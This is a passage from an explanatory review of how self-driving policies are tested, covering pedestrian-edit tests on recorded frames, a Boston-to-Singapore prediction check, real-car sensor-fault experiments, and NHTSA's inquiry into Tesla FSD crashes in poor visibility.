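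Even so, the main finding doesn't depend on the rule. Across the 787 cases, each policy's median planned distance changed by no more than eight centimetres when the pedestrian was visible, so the typical plan neither braked nor swerved. The nearly equal collision rates in the table also support this finding.

The ordinary open-loop scores do not show any of this. Removing the pedestrian changed the distance from the recorded path by at most seven centimetres. On NAVSIM's score, AutoVLA came first of the six over all 783 Singapore scenes but fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby. Most of the differences in the full ranking came from how well each policy stayed on the correct part of the road.

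### From Boston to Singapore

To test whether their results held in other places, the researchers used 88 nuScenes frames from Boston, where traffic keeps to the right, to make seven predictions about 148 frames from Singapore, where it keeps to the left. They wrote the predictions down before computing any results for Singapore. They judged the predictions on five policies, because NVIDIA released Alpamayo-1.5 too late to be included. Six of the seven predictions are shown below.

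| Prediction | Result in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Darkening moves every policy's plans more than removing the pedestrian | Held |
| The policies keep their order by planned distance | Held (rank correlation 0.90) |
| The policies keep their order by how steady their plans are when the pedestrian needs no reaction | Held (0.60, the minimum set in advance) |
| SimLingo collides most, and seeing the pedestrian changes its rate by less than 3 points | Held (2.7 points) |
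| Seeing the pedestrian has little safety benefit for any policy | Failed: the margin of error was too wide for two policies |
| More than 70% of the exact values stay within Boston's margin of error | Failed (60%) |

The seventh prediction was about the directions in which the two edits moved the plans. The researchers found the opposite of what they expected and dropped the measure.

The lighting result is the strongest because it held for every policy separately. The steadiness result is much weaker because, with only five policies, about one random ordering in six would reach a rank correlation of 0.60. The test shows that the policies behaved similarly in both cities, but it can't show that either set of results predicts what happens when a policy controls the car.

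In a further analysis, which the researchers call exploratory, the Boston ranking for steadiness closely matched how well the policies kept clear of pedestrians in the NAVSIM scenes (0.83), while the NAVSIM leaderboard did not (0.09). But a count of how often unedited plans hit a pedestrian in the nuScenes frames matched almost as closely (0.81). The edits are therefore more useful for explaining why a policy comes too close to pedestrians than for predicting which policies will.

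### How much the recorded frames can show

All these plans are open-loop, so the check-up can't show whether a car would have braked a moment later. The stated speeds of 4 and 8 m/s also contradict the images in scenes where the car was stationary. This matters most for AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5, because they receive several past frames, which show that the car isn't moving.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded much more strongly to the pedestrians that Theodoridis and colleagues inserted into real images than to those in the check-up, where seeing the pedestrian made no difference to its collision rate. Its weak response in the check-up may partly reflect an unfamiliar camera arrangement, since the nuScenes cameras only approximately match the views it expects. However, Cercola's tests also found that it brakes too little for obstacles its features encode.

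SimLingo trained only in CARLA, where it usually braked for unfamiliar road users. On real images, its plans were erratic and often moved closer to the pedestrian. This may simply be because real images look so different, and it shows that good behaviour in a simulator may not carry over to the road. The other five policies trained on real driving and barely responded to the pedestrian, so simulated graphics can't be the general explanation for plans that ignore a visible hazard.

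The edits also do not show whether the policies were copying their past motion or had never learned to yield. Ma's tests of LatentDriver did not settle this either.

### Sensor faults on a real street

Tests with a real car are closed-loop. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) corrupted the sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself along a public street. They used 41 camera faults and 31 LiDAR faults. The camera faults came from PerturbationDrive, a software library that its developers had first used in simulation.

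The tests covered two separate driving systems. The first, a small network based on NVIDIA's early steering model DAVE-2, computes a steering angle from a single camera image. It was trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the same street. The second uses LiDAR and hand-written rules. It removes the ground points, groups the remaining points into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and plans a path around the boxes.

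The street is 450 metres long and has three curves and no lane markings. Parked vehicles stick out into the lane, but there are no junctions or pedestrian crossings. The car drove at a fixed 20 km/h on part of this route. Each fault went through three stages:

1. The researchers applied it to a 128-second recording and compared each system's output with its output on clean data.
2. They replayed recorded data on the car's own computers to check that the software could apply the fault fast enough, within 33 milliseconds for a camera image and 200 for a LiDAR scan.
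3. They applied it to live data on the road, starting at the strongest level and moving to weaker ones after a failure.

Some of the most detailed weather models were too slow for the second stage. Two snow simulations took about 22 and 36 seconds per LiDAR scan. On the road, the researchers used a simpler model, in which a point at distance d stays in the scan with probability e^(−αd), where α sets the strength of the snow, rain or fog.

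### Mild errors that caused crashes

The offline measure for the camera network was how much its steering changed from its output on clean images. The table converts the reported squared errors at each fault's worst level into a typical steering-wheel angle.

| Camera fault | Typical steering change offline | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter (keeps edges and fine detail) | 18° | Collided at the strongest level, after 96% of the route |
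| Pixelation | 36° | Oversteered at the strongest level, after 72% of the route |
| Glass blur (as through frosted glass) | 41° | Oversteered at the three strongest levels |
| Image compression | 49° | Oversteered at the three strongest levels |
| Evened-out brightness | 65° | Finished at the strongest level, with very unsteady steering |
| Raindrops | 79° | Finished at the strongest level |

An average error over a recording doesn't show when the errors occur or in which direction. Large errors that alternate between left and right partly cancel out, while a smaller error in the same direction at every step can steer the car into a parked vehicle. A brief error also matters far more on a bend beside parked cars than on a clear stretch. Most of the camera network's failures occurred at a few places on the route.

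Offline error still roughly predicted failure on the road, with a rank correlation of 0.56 across all combinations of camera fault and strength. But none of the five combinations with the largest offline errors was among the five with the highest failure rates. This mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers apparently drove each combination only once. Many combinations therefore tie at a failure rate of 100%, and the choice of the top five is partly arbitrary.

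The LiDAR system showed similar mismatches. With scattered noise, it kept about 95% of its usual detections even in the worst case, but the drive failed at all three levels. Randomly thinning the scan removed more than a third of the detections, but the car still finished the route at the strongest level. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles sometimes disappeared briefly from the system's detections. This barely affects the average number of detections but may keep the planner from settling on a path.

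These failures aren't evidence of learned shortcuts. The LiDAR system finds obstacles with hand-written rules, so it had no training data to learn a misleading cue from. The camera network may have learned shortcuts, such as steering by landmarks on its one street, but nobody tested for them. It also had no ego history or target point to rely on, and its speed was fixed, so it could not have braked for a hazard.

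The experiments compare tests on recordings with driving on the road, and their results support closed-loop testing in general. But the researchers did not recreate the street in a simulator, so the results can't show how well a crash in CARLA predicts one in a real car. Luo's trials with a van and a dummy pedestrian come closer to answering that question, but there were too few to settle it.

### Training on damaged images

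Lambertenghi and colleagues then made one damaged copy of each training image, with a random fault at a random strength, and trained the camera network further on both the copies and the originals. They drove the old and new versions three times each over the full route in ordinary conditions and in four kinds of real disturbance: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops.

Both versions finished all three ordinary drives. The new version also finished all 12 drives in the other conditions, while the old version finished only one, on the wet road. Two of the old version's drives in low sun ended in collisions in the first 15% of the route. In ordinary conditions, the new version deviated from the reference path by an average of 1.02 metres, compared with 1.18 metres for the old version.

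The difference is too large to plausibly be chance, although the weather can't have been identical for every drive. Part of the improvement might come from the extra training itself, because the experiment didn't include a network given the same amount of extra training on clean images. The disturbances weren't entirely new to the network, since the artificial faults included raindrops and glare.

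Fu and colleagues found much less benefit for rain and snow, but their training covered only blur and dimming and left the image-processing part of the policy unchanged. Lambertenghi's training covered dozens of faults and changed the whole network. Following one familiar street is also far easier than responding to traffic. The drives show that the new version could still steer around parked cars when the windscreen was muddy, but they do not show whether it would notice a pedestrian.

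### Crashes involving cars already in use

Crash investigations examine failures in real traffic, but they seldom reveal what the driving software relied on. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based system that a human driver has to supervise, copes with glare, fog and airborne dust. In March 2026 it moved the inquiry to a more detailed stage covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents that may be related. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact, and in some it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In the latest published step, in August, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete one of its answers.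 A report that a car failed to brake in glare can't show whether the software relied on a shortcut, because the glare may have hidden the vehicle ahead completely, or the software may have had enough information and followed another cue. To distinguish the two, investigators would need the software's inputs and planned path, and ideally a second run of the same scene without the glare. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for videos, logs, planned paths and the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust. The public record is also incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) concerns crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they happened. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*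 (Popa, 2026), Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes in two other fatal crashes, and the company redacted the reasons from the public reports.
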